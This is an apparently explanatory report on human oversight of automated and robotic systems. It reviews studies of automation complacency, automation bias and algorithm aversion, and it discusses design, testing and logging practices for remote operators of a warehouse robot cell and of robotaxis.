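*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system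 had a constant detection rate were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

When monitoring was participants' only task, however, they very efficiently detected the malfunctions that the system missed, regardless of its reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from dividing attention between tasks, as remote operators do when they answer requests from one arm while eleven others run unattended. A learned controller that works equally well for weeks is also more like the system with constant reliability than the one whose reliability alternated.

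A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to both forms of over-reliance, which researchers call errors of omission (missing a problem that the aid did not point out) and errors of commission (following the aid's wrong instruction).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

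The results are in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

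The students relied on the aid too much, but too much trust does not seem to explain this, because they underestimated how reliable it was. When asked afterwards, they estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right. The true figure was 94 per cent for both.

In the 1999 article by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it, 88.7 compared with 83.7. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. On those events, students with the aid gave about 6.2 fewer correct responses, while on the other 88 they gave about 11.2 more. The aid would therefore have done more harm than good only if an error on one of the 12 events was more than about 1.8 times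 as harmful as an error on one of the other 88. That could well be the case in a picking cell, because the failures that a monitor misses may include some of the most unusual and damaging ones.

People may follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Approving the proposal for arm 7 takes one button press, while checking the gripper means opening another camera view and looking closely.

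### Following a faulty robot

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether seeing a robot fail made people less likely to follow it in a simulated emergency. The robot guided each participant to a meeting room in an office building, but for some participants it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Once the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. The robot, now lit in red, pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door through which the participant had come in.

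Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all 26 people in its main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. The researchers then tried more serious failures with further volunteers, bringing the total to 42, most of them students. In one variation, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

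Following the robot to the back exit was not necessarily a mistake, since there was an exit there. Going towards the blocked room is much clearer evidence of over-reliance, and only some participants did that. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists more ordinary explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have realised they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

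In earlier simulations by the same group, which lacked a realistic emergency, people behaved differently and did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes. Wagner, who worked on the smoke experiment, argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. It would also be risky to assume that an operator who calmly rejects bad proposals on an ordinary shift will still reject them when a bin is about to fall on someone.

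### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

People can also stop using a system that performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

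Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. All then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten predictions. Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, the model was off by 23 percentile points on average and the participants by 27.

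People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They were also less confident in it. Confidence was about 2.5 on a five-point scale among those who saw only the model's predictions, compared with 3.0 among those who saw nothing. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

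The pattern held when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. It also held when participants chose between the model and another person, rather than between the model and themselves. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it perform.

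Here too, participants' behaviour did not match their attitudes. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and in the human still bet on the human.

This looks like the opposite of what Skitka and colleagues found, but the situations were very different. Participants in the prediction experiments saw the true result after every practice prediction, so they could see each of the model's errors, and they could easily use their own judgement instead. Skitka's students had to look for the aid's errors while doing several other things. People may therefore tend to reject a system when its errors are easy to see and they can easily do its work themselves, and to rely too much on one whose errors are hidden and laborious to check. This explanation fits both results, but neither set of experiments tested it.

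Participants in the prediction experiments also faced an all-or-nothing choice. A shift manager faces a similar choice when deciding whether to switch off the recommendation software after a bad week. An operator who judges proposals individually, however, can reject the bad ones and still use the good ones.

### Advice from AI systems in 2026

Two recent studies measured how often people follow wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Although the cadets were more careful about wrong advice, they did not appear to be similarly more willing to accept correct advice.

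The percentages are probably shares of all cases, including those in which the advice was right. The public followed wrong advice 143 times, which is 9.0 per cent of that group's full sample of 1,592. If the sample includes cases with correct advice, people followed more than 9.0 per cent of the wrong advice. In the 200-recommendation example, the same method would give 12 per cent over-reliance instead of 60 per cent, because the operators followed wrong advice in 24 of 200 cases. The study also covers only errors of commission, so it doesn't show how often people miss a problem that an AI system fails to mention.

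In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with computers to answer questions. They missed 3.9 per cent of opportunities to benefit from the computer's help, and the computer misled them on 1.7 per cent of opportunities. The paper cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, although this varied considerably with context.

Neither study involved robots, and rejecting good advice about a robot can have worse consequences than losing a point on a quiz. An operator who rejects a correct proposal to stop an arm may let it crush a pack. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure under-trust as carefully as over-reliance, which gets more attention because its failures are more dramatic.

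### Students, professionals and trained operators

Most participants in the classic experiments were students. They had little at stake and about an hour's experience with the task, and they often saw more errors in one session than an operator of a good system sees in weeks. Trained operators know the task well and may lose their jobs if they make a serious mistake.

Some evidence suggests that this makes them more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Three others tested professionals on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested professionals on suitable tasks. Incentives could explain part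 of the difference, since *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies common incentive schemes as one cause of over-reliance on AI advice. The nurses and doctors in the labour ward simulation accepted only about 11 per cent of the bad advice, compared with 65 per cent for Skitka's students, although much of the bad advice in the simulation was obviously wrong.

Expertise doesn't always protect people, though. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms. The experimenters had an AI system suggest a wrong rating for 12 of the mammograms. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Experience helped a great deal, but the share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists.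 The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

Time pressure also differs between the laboratory and a busy shift, but its effect is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and may depend on the task.

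Professionals therefore probably make fewer of these errors than students do, but error rates vary too much between tasks to apply a figure from radiology or aviation to the warehouse cell. Unlike all of these participants, remote operators also have to judge a physical scene through cameras. A skilled mechanic who would notice loose film at once standing beside arm 7 might miss it on a screen, and the acceptance log would record that as over-reliance.

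## Design choices that change how operators rely on recommendations

Operators may follow fewer wrong recommendations if they have a clearer picture of the problem, an easier way to check the recommendation or a reason to pause before approving it. Many of these changes slow operators down, and some make them reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

### Asking for the operator's own judgment first

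When a screen shows a proposal immediately, operators can easily look only for reasons to agree. If they must first answer "What is wrong with arm 7?", they have to examine the scene, and if their answer differs from the proposal, they have a reason to look again. Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance this way cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such design choices online with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The others either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to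 see it.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across the three forcing designs. With forcing, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People who worked without AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them.

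Over all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong and forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on those meals, these averages imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent on the rest. The gain and the loss would balance if about a fifth of suggestions were wrong. If only 2 per cent were wrong, the errors that forcing prevents would have to be about 13 times as harmful as the ones it adds for forcing to break even. The loss of 5 points is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but making people doubt a good system probably causes some loss of this kind.

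The other drawback is the added time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Half of them worked against two on-screen timers. The table compares those who saw the AI's advice before answering with those who answered first.

| | Advice first, no timers | Own answer first, no timers | Advice first, timers | Own answer first, timers |
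| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice followed | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Correct answers | 77% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 | 41 | 55 |

Without timers, none of the differences between seeing the advice first and answering first was significant. Under time pressure, answering first reduced over-reliance but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, with similar accuracy. At these rates, a person who sees the advice first would get about 22 puzzles right in 20 minutes, and one who answers first would get about 17.

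In the warehouse cell, the delay would also hold up the arms waiting in the queue. If each request took 104 seconds instead of 90, the mean wait with two operators would rise from about 51 seconds to about 96 under the standard queueing model. Asking operators for a judgment first therefore makes more sense for a few high-stakes decisions than for every request.

The method can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had similarly found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more. Participants also tended to like a design less when it protected them better from wrong suggestions, so operators may well switch the question off if they can.

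### Showing how confident the software is

A confidence figure is meant to show operators which recommendations are most worth checking. Suppose the cell's software makes 1,000 recommendations. It shows 99 per cent confidence on 900 of them, of which 9 are wrong, and 89 per cent on the other 100, of which 11 are wrong. An operator who checks only the second group checks a tenth of the recommendations and can catch 11 of the 20 errors, but misses the 9 in the high-confidence group.

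Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested confidence displays on three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. When participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, they were right 82 per cent of the time alone, and the AI system was right 84 per cent of the time. Participants who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Participants with this display also did better than either people or the system alone on book reviews and on questions from a law school admission test.

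However, no group saw the recommendation without a confidence figure, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the figure. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to uncertain suggestions made no significant difference.

People also interpret confidence figures differently. In a sample of comments, 90 participants mentioned using confidence, and about a quarter of them described a fixed cut-off below which they distrusted the system. Most cut-offs were between 80 and 100 per cent, but one was as low as 65. Operators with different cut-offs would treat the same message from arm 7 differently, so a company should agree on one cut-off and explain what it means.

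Showing operators the software's confidence is one of the least time-consuming remedies, because a number is quick to read. But the stated confidence has to match the software's real error rate. The review classifier's raw figures didn't, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct them first. A correction made on familiar packs may not hold for a new one. For example, the software could report 95 per cent confidence that a pack is slippery because its data included no examples of film on a gripper.

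### Explanations and the cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues found little evidence that explaining a recommendation helps people spot a bad one. On the beer reviews, highlighting the words that had most influenced the classifier gave 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent for showing only its confidence. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. They generally made people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

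One likely reason is that some people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. Another is that an explanation directs attention to the evidence for one answer. If the praise at the start of a beer review is highlighted, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint at the end. Similarly, an explanation that blames a slippery pack could draw an operator's attention away from the gripper.

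Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance on a classifier by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed less with uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Making people doubt a recommendation improves their accuracy only if they can find a better answer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make the AI's answers any easier to check. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

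Five studies with 731 people in total tested this. In the main task, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI system suggested the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves fairly easily, the drawn path did not measurably reduce over-reliance.
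- In large mazes, where following a line is much easier than searching for a way out, it did reduce over-reliance and also raised accuracy.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because readers had to trace them on the maze.
- When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and it practically announced the error.
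- Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

The two sets of results are compatible. A highlighted phrase in a review shows what influenced the classifier, but the reader still has to judge the whole review, whereas a maze path that goes through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong. The mazes are a favourable case, though, because the explanation always contained visible evidence of the error. A robot's explanation often won't, since software that could detect the film would not have identified the pack as the cause.

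Whether checking a proposal is worthwhile depends on how long the check takes. Suppose 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, a wrong approval wastes ten minutes, and a check always reveals the error. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds per proposal. If the operator has to open another camera view and study it for 20 seconds, checking every proposal takes more time than it saves, and it is reasonable to skip the check. If the message already contains a close-up of the gripper that takes 3 seconds to inspect, checking is worthwhile. For arm 7, the picture would probably help the operator more than any sentence about why the pack slipped.

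### Letting people adjust a recommendation

An operator who can only accept or reject a plan may reject one that is mostly right. Letting operators correct the weak part should reduce under-trust, and it gives them a reason to look at the plan's individual parts. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which software broke a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit. This made users better at checking and steering the results.

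The strategies for the game Risk that Dodeja and colleagues used have a form that would suit recommendations operators can edit in part. Each strategy rates six goals as favourable, neutral or unfavourable and adds limits, such as the number of troops needed to defend a country. With a recommendation in this form, a shift manager could keep "finish the lorry orders first" but raise the speed limit for one arm. However, the study didn't let participants edit the strategies.

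The main danger is that people anchor on the proposal, treating it as a starting point and not moving far enough from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They could enter any number. On average, their final estimates weighted their own earlier figure by 0.55 and the system's by 0.44. An expert who had first estimated 20 per cent and then saw 40 would typically end up near 29.

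A genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had correctly judged whether a sample met this limit switched to the wrong answer after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. In 29 others, good advice corrected an expert's mistake. The advice still made estimates more accurate on average, so anchoring was not a reason to remove the system.

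Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The pathologists also relied more on the system under the countdown. These 2026 results partly confirm those of Swaroop and colleagues. Time pressure increased reliance on AI in both experiments, but only Swaroop's puzzle solvers followed wrong advice more often. The pathologists were experienced professionals, and those with more experience relied on the system less.

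Adjustments also can't fix a recommendation that proposes the wrong kind of action. If there is film on arm 7's gripper, changing where the arm puts the pack won't remove it. Adjusting takes time too, so it suits a manager's plan for the next hour better than a single pick.

### Training with failures

People who have only seen a system work may not know what its errors look like. Training can show them examples, such as recordings in which the software attributes a problem to the pack when the cause is a dirty gripper. The best examples would be mistakes that look plausible but leave a visible trace, because operators need to learn where to look. A general warning is much less effective. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students received one and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

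The maze studies suggest that seeing an AI system fail isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. Every participant practised with the system before the test, saw it make mistakes and learned the right answers immediately, but over-reliance still rose as the mazes got harder. Because everyone had this practice, the studies don't show how much it helped. Buçinca and colleagues also point to research on medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors as they made a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

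Failures that are too obvious may instead lead operators to dismiss good advice. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every answer whether the AI system had been right. Among those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30 per cent said they mostly ignored the system on the book reviews, where most people could easily see its mistakes, compared with 11 per cent on the law questions. A training course full of absurd errors might have the same effect, so it should also include many correct recommendations.

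The pace of training may also matter. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked with a timer, they stayed fast even when it was off. It therefore seems sensible to teach operators to check carefully first and add timers later. This training takes paid time away from the queue, and it has to change when an updated controller begins to fail in new ways.

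### Test cases in daily work

A company can also mix cases with known answers into operators' normal requests. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In the warehouse cell, the software could occasionally replay a recorded fault with a wrong proposal, then notify the operator that it was a test.

The two operators together handle 48 requests an hour, or 192 each in an eight-hour shift. If 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, each operator meets about four wrong ones per shift, and finding them means investigating all 192. Two test cases per shift would take about three minutes, and their right answers would be known in advance. They would also raise the share of wrong proposals from 2 to 3 per cent, so operators who check would find errors more often.

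Test cases with known answers let a company reward accuracy instead of agreement, which should help if operators respond to incentives as the maze solvers did. They can also identify operators who need a different screen. In the timed puzzles, people who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of participants who saw a mix of designs under time pressure, separating out the half who over-relied most. On hard puzzles, answering before seeing the advice raised this group's accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. The other half were faster when they saw the advice first, and about as accurate. A company could therefore ask for a judgment first only from operators who miss many test cases, though nobody in that experiment was a trained operator.

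Test cases stop working if operators can recognise them, perhaps because the arm on the overview screen is still moving. Some also need to contain correct proposals, or operators will learn to reject anything that looks like a test. The software should send tests only when no real request is waiting, cancel them if one arrives, and prevent any answer to a test from moving a real arm.

### Reducing needless interventions

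An operator may also stop a robot because its movements look dangerous, even though it is doing well. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried to prevent this by changing how robots move. The researchers assume that an operator predicts where a robot is heading from a rough idea of how sharply it can turn. An operator who underestimates this steps in when the robot would have turned in time.

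Their method first estimates where each person begins to worry:

1. The person watches simulated robots approach an obstacle and intervenes when a crash seems likely.
2. For each of several possible turning abilities, the software calculates a safety score for every position and direction of the robot. The score falls as the robot gets closer to being unable to avoid the obstacle.
3. The software assumes that the person intervenes around a certain score, with some random variation. It picks the turning ability that best explains the recorded interventions and takes their average score as the person's limit.
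4. From then on, the robots turn away from obstacles they have detected before they cross that limit.

Twelve people then supervised teams of simulated robots that detected each obstacle 80 per cent of the time. They had to remove the obstacles the robots missed, and lost points for every removal and twice as many for a crash. They made an average of 12.5 needless interventions per trial with robots that turned at the last safe moment, compared with 7.3 with robots that had learned the person's limit.

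A simpler method, in which the robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size, reduced needless interventions to 4.7, not significantly different from the 7.3 with the learned limit. The learned limit allowed shorter detours for most participants, but people didn't clearly prefer either method. Developers could therefore try a larger margin before building a model of each operator.

A robot that turns back exactly where a person intervenes on average should still cause about half of the needless interventions, because the person sometimes worries earlier. In the experiment, 58 per cent remained. Suppose the co-worker in the warehouse cell reaches for the stop button when an arm's hand is, on average, 25 centimetres from the edge of its area, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An arm that turns back at 25 centimetres would still cause half of the needless stops, and one that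 turns back at 35 centimetres would cause about 2 per cent of them. Turning back earlier shrinks the arm's working area and may slow its picks.

Such a margin could also make real failures easier to see. If an arm that is working properly always turns back before anyone would worry, one that keeps going has probably failed to detect something.

In the 2026 tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, one participant with some experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. A message such as "Trying a second grasp, usually done in 8 seconds" might encourage novices to wait too and so avoid needless interventions, although the study didn't test such a message.

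On a standard scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their workload at 39 on average with the alert rule that Jiang and colleagues tested on the robot Spot, 44 with the simple alerts, and 52 with no alerts. Both this rule and the method in the experiment by McPherson and colleagues helped people direct their effort better, but neither significantly changed their trust in the robots.

### Ten seconds or ten minutes

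Suppose a box jams the shared conveyor belt, and in ten seconds the boxes behind it will start to fall. The software recommends stopping the four arms that feed the belt. The shift manager should see this one action, a picture with the jam marked, and a cancel button. Asking for the manager's own judgment first could use up the ten seconds, since it added 14 seconds to each puzzle in the timed experiment. The manager also shouldn't be given speeds or other numbers to set, because the pathologists' worst errors became larger under a ten-second countdown. If the manager doesn't respond, the arms should stop anyway, because a short stop is easy to undo and falling boxes may not be.

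The manager has ten minutes, which is enough time for a slower design. Suppose the software recommends running arm 11 with its worn gripper pad until the end of the shift. The screen should first show the drop counts and a recent photo of the pad, and ask the manager to choose between replacing it now, later or after the shift. It should then show the recommendation, with the expected cost of each choice and a way to change the time of the repair. The worn pad causes one extra drop every six minutes, so taking another minute to decide does little harm. If the manager and the software still disagree, the co-worker can inspect the pad.

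## Testing the oversight before use and after each update

Oversight can be poor even with a good monitor and a clear screen. Suppose the monitor in the warehouse cell catches 95 per cent of failures, and an operator answers 95 per cent of its alarms in time. The operator then picks the right response in 90 per cent of cases, and the arm carries it out correctly 99 per cent of the time. If these steps fail independently, the cell deals correctly with only about 80 per cent of failures. An acceptance test, which the cell must pass before it goes into service, should therefore start with a physical fault and follow it through to what the arm and the people do in response.

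### An acceptance test for the whole chain

The operators who will do the job should take the test, at their usual workload and without knowing when a fault will occur. The pass marks below are suggestions, and a company would have to add its own time limits.

| Test | What the testers do | The cell passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded failure | Stick film to a gripper, loosen a camera or wedge a pack under the rim of the bin | The arm becomes safe before it does damage, and somebody fixes the real cause |
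| Surge | Switch off the lights so that all twelve arms ask for help at once | No waiting arm blocks another, and operators see one shared problem instead of twelve |
| Lost connection | Cut the link while an operator is driving an arm, then restore it | The arm stops, and ignores any command sent before the cut |
| Wrong recommendation | Replace a correct proposal with a plausible wrong one | Operators reject it often enough, and fixed limits block anything dangerous |
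| Absent operator | Have an operator accept a request and walk away | The request passes to someone else at its deadline, and the arm stays safe |

Self-driving vehicle companies have planned for several of these events, according to letters in the same collection as Interiano's. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, Zoox can transfer sessions to another centre during a fire drill, and Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers a request. But the letters only describe how the systems should behave, and the San Francisco blackout showed that a sensible plan can fail when requests surge.

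Testers should also combine faults. A lighting failure causes a surge and spoils the camera images at once, and it may well happen while one of the two operators is on a break. Some of these tests will fail, so the testers should use cheap packs and keep everyone out of the arms' reach.

### What a sample can prove

Oversight can get a perfect score in a small test and still miss failures in use. If it misses 5 per cent of failures, the probability that it catches all of 60 seeded failures is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. So 60 independent trials without a miss are just enough to rule out a miss rate above about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not enough to rule out a rate of 4 per cent.

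If *n* trials produce no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate *p* is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit from 4.9 to about 7.7 per cent. The testers would need 93 trials to allow for one miss and stay within 5 per cent.

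In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) moved a box by 5 centimetres in each of ten attempts to make the robot's grasp fail. Their monitor alerted the operator at the right time in all ten, and made no needless requests in ten normal attempts. It did much better than two older methods in the same test, but with so few attempts, either error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers try twelve kinds of fault five times each, and the oversight either always catches a given kind or always misses it, the 60 trials give no more information than twelve, and the limit is 22 per cent. Testing 60 different faults would show more than repeating a few, although repetition helps measure how much the operators' responses vary.

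Even then, the result applies only to the mix of faults that the testers chose, and people tend to think of faults they have already seen. Drawing some of the tests at random from the records of similar cells would help, as would keeping others secret from the developers.

Tests should check for needless interventions as well as missed failures, because needless interventions can spoil good picks. *RESCUE* could measure this by replaying attempts in simulation. On real arms, testers can approximate a replay by setting up the same scene twice and running it once with the oversight and once without. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports such a comparison for 200 pairs of attempts. Its overseer was a vision-language model that could reword the robot's instruction or take control.

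| | Succeeded without the overseer | Failed without the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded with the overseer | 104 | 37 |
| Failed with the overseer | 11 | 48 |

The success rate rose from 57.5 per cent without the overseer to 70.5 per cent with it. Thirty-seven attempts succeeded only with the overseer. In 23 of these, the robot got stuck on a step, the overseer intervened, and the robot then completed that step. In 10 others, the overseer never intervened, so these were not rescues; the robot just did better on another try. Chance differences between the two runs should roughly cancel out in the totals.

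### What to log

After a failure, investigators need to reconstruct what everyone knew at the time. For the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin, the open question is what the operator could see. A useful log for the warehouse cell would include:

- the versions of the controller, the monitor and the recommendation software, and the threshold in force
- the monitor's score throughout every attempt, including attempts without an alarm
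- the message, proposal and camera images exactly as they appeared on the operator's screen, with the delay
- the times of the alarm, the request, the opening of the message, the answer and the arm's response
- who answered, what they chose, and which other views they opened first
- every automatic slowdown, replan, stop and reset, counted separately from human interventions
- how each attempt ended, and the number of picks and hours of operation

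When a session ends, May Mobility deletes the raw data that its vehicles streamed to remote staff, but it records the staff's screens throughout each shift. The recordings may be more useful in an investigation because they show what the staff saw.

The companies also use their logs to evaluate operators. Waymo withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, and Tesla takes operators off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Aurora's letter describes a broader response, in which investigators look for the causes of an error and may change the software or the procedure instead of retraining the operator. That seems wiser for errors like a wrong answer to an ambiguous question, since the question would still be ambiguous after one operator was retrained.

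### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

Managers want fewer interventions, but the example below shows two very different situations in which operators intervene half as often. The example assumes that operators intervene only in attempts that would otherwise fail.

| In 10,000 picks | At first | The controller has improved | Operators have stopped checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that would fail without help | 500 | 250 | 500 |
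| Interventions | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Failures that nobody catches | 100 | 50 | 300 |

The difference appears in the attempts where nobody intervened. If someone reviews a random 500 of these, they should find about five failures at first, two or three if the controller has improved, and fifteen if the operators have stopped checking. At ten seconds of video each, the review takes less than an hour and a half. The inserted test cases described earlier can show whether operators still check the proposals they receive, but only this review covers arms that never sent a help request.

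A model by Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), makes the ambiguity more precise. A person compares the value of the action they would take with the value of what they expect the robot to do. If the difference is *A* and the effort of intervening is *c*, the probability that they step in is Φ(*A* − *c*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this model, the intervention rate can fall without any improvement in the robot. With *A* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the person steps in 69 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 31 per cent if a clumsier control panel raises *c* to 1.5, or if *c* stays at 0.5 but the person comes to think better of the robot, so that *A* drops to 0.

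The rate of human intervention can also fall because software has taken over the interventions. In five tasks on real robots, *UniIntervene++* (2026) needed human intervention at an average rate of 0.77 per cent during training, compared with 54.03 per cent for an older method. Including interventions by software, its total rate was 56.04 per cent. The method saved people time, but its low rate of human intervention doesn't mean that the controller could run without intervention.

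### Why the robotaxi companies keep their rates private

Senator Edward J. Markey's 2026 letters also asked the seven companies how often their vehicles call for remote help and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. His office found that none would disclose these figures.

Waymo, May Mobility, Tesla and Aurora cited trade secrets or proprietary information as their reason for leaving the figures out. Nuro wrote that the details requested could also create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. Motional and Zoox gave no reason. Waymo added that the raw number of requests is not very informative about its cars, because the cars resolve most requests themselves before a person answers. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly and that companies' figures are not comparable because there is no standard definition.

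The argument about comparability has some merit. *BEE* (2026), a study of robot learning, cautions that even the intervention rates in its own comparison of training methods cannot be compared directly. But this is a better reason to publish a definition with each figure than to publish nothing. Waymo's objection is weaker, because the senator had asked separately about the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the driving plan.

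In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent. If all other requests stayed constant, total requests fell by almost nine-tenths. But the same percentages would result if requests about obstacles stayed constant and all others multiplied by 141. The first explanation is far more plausible, and Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. Only a count per mile or per trip, however, could confirm that requests fell.

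### How interventions become training data

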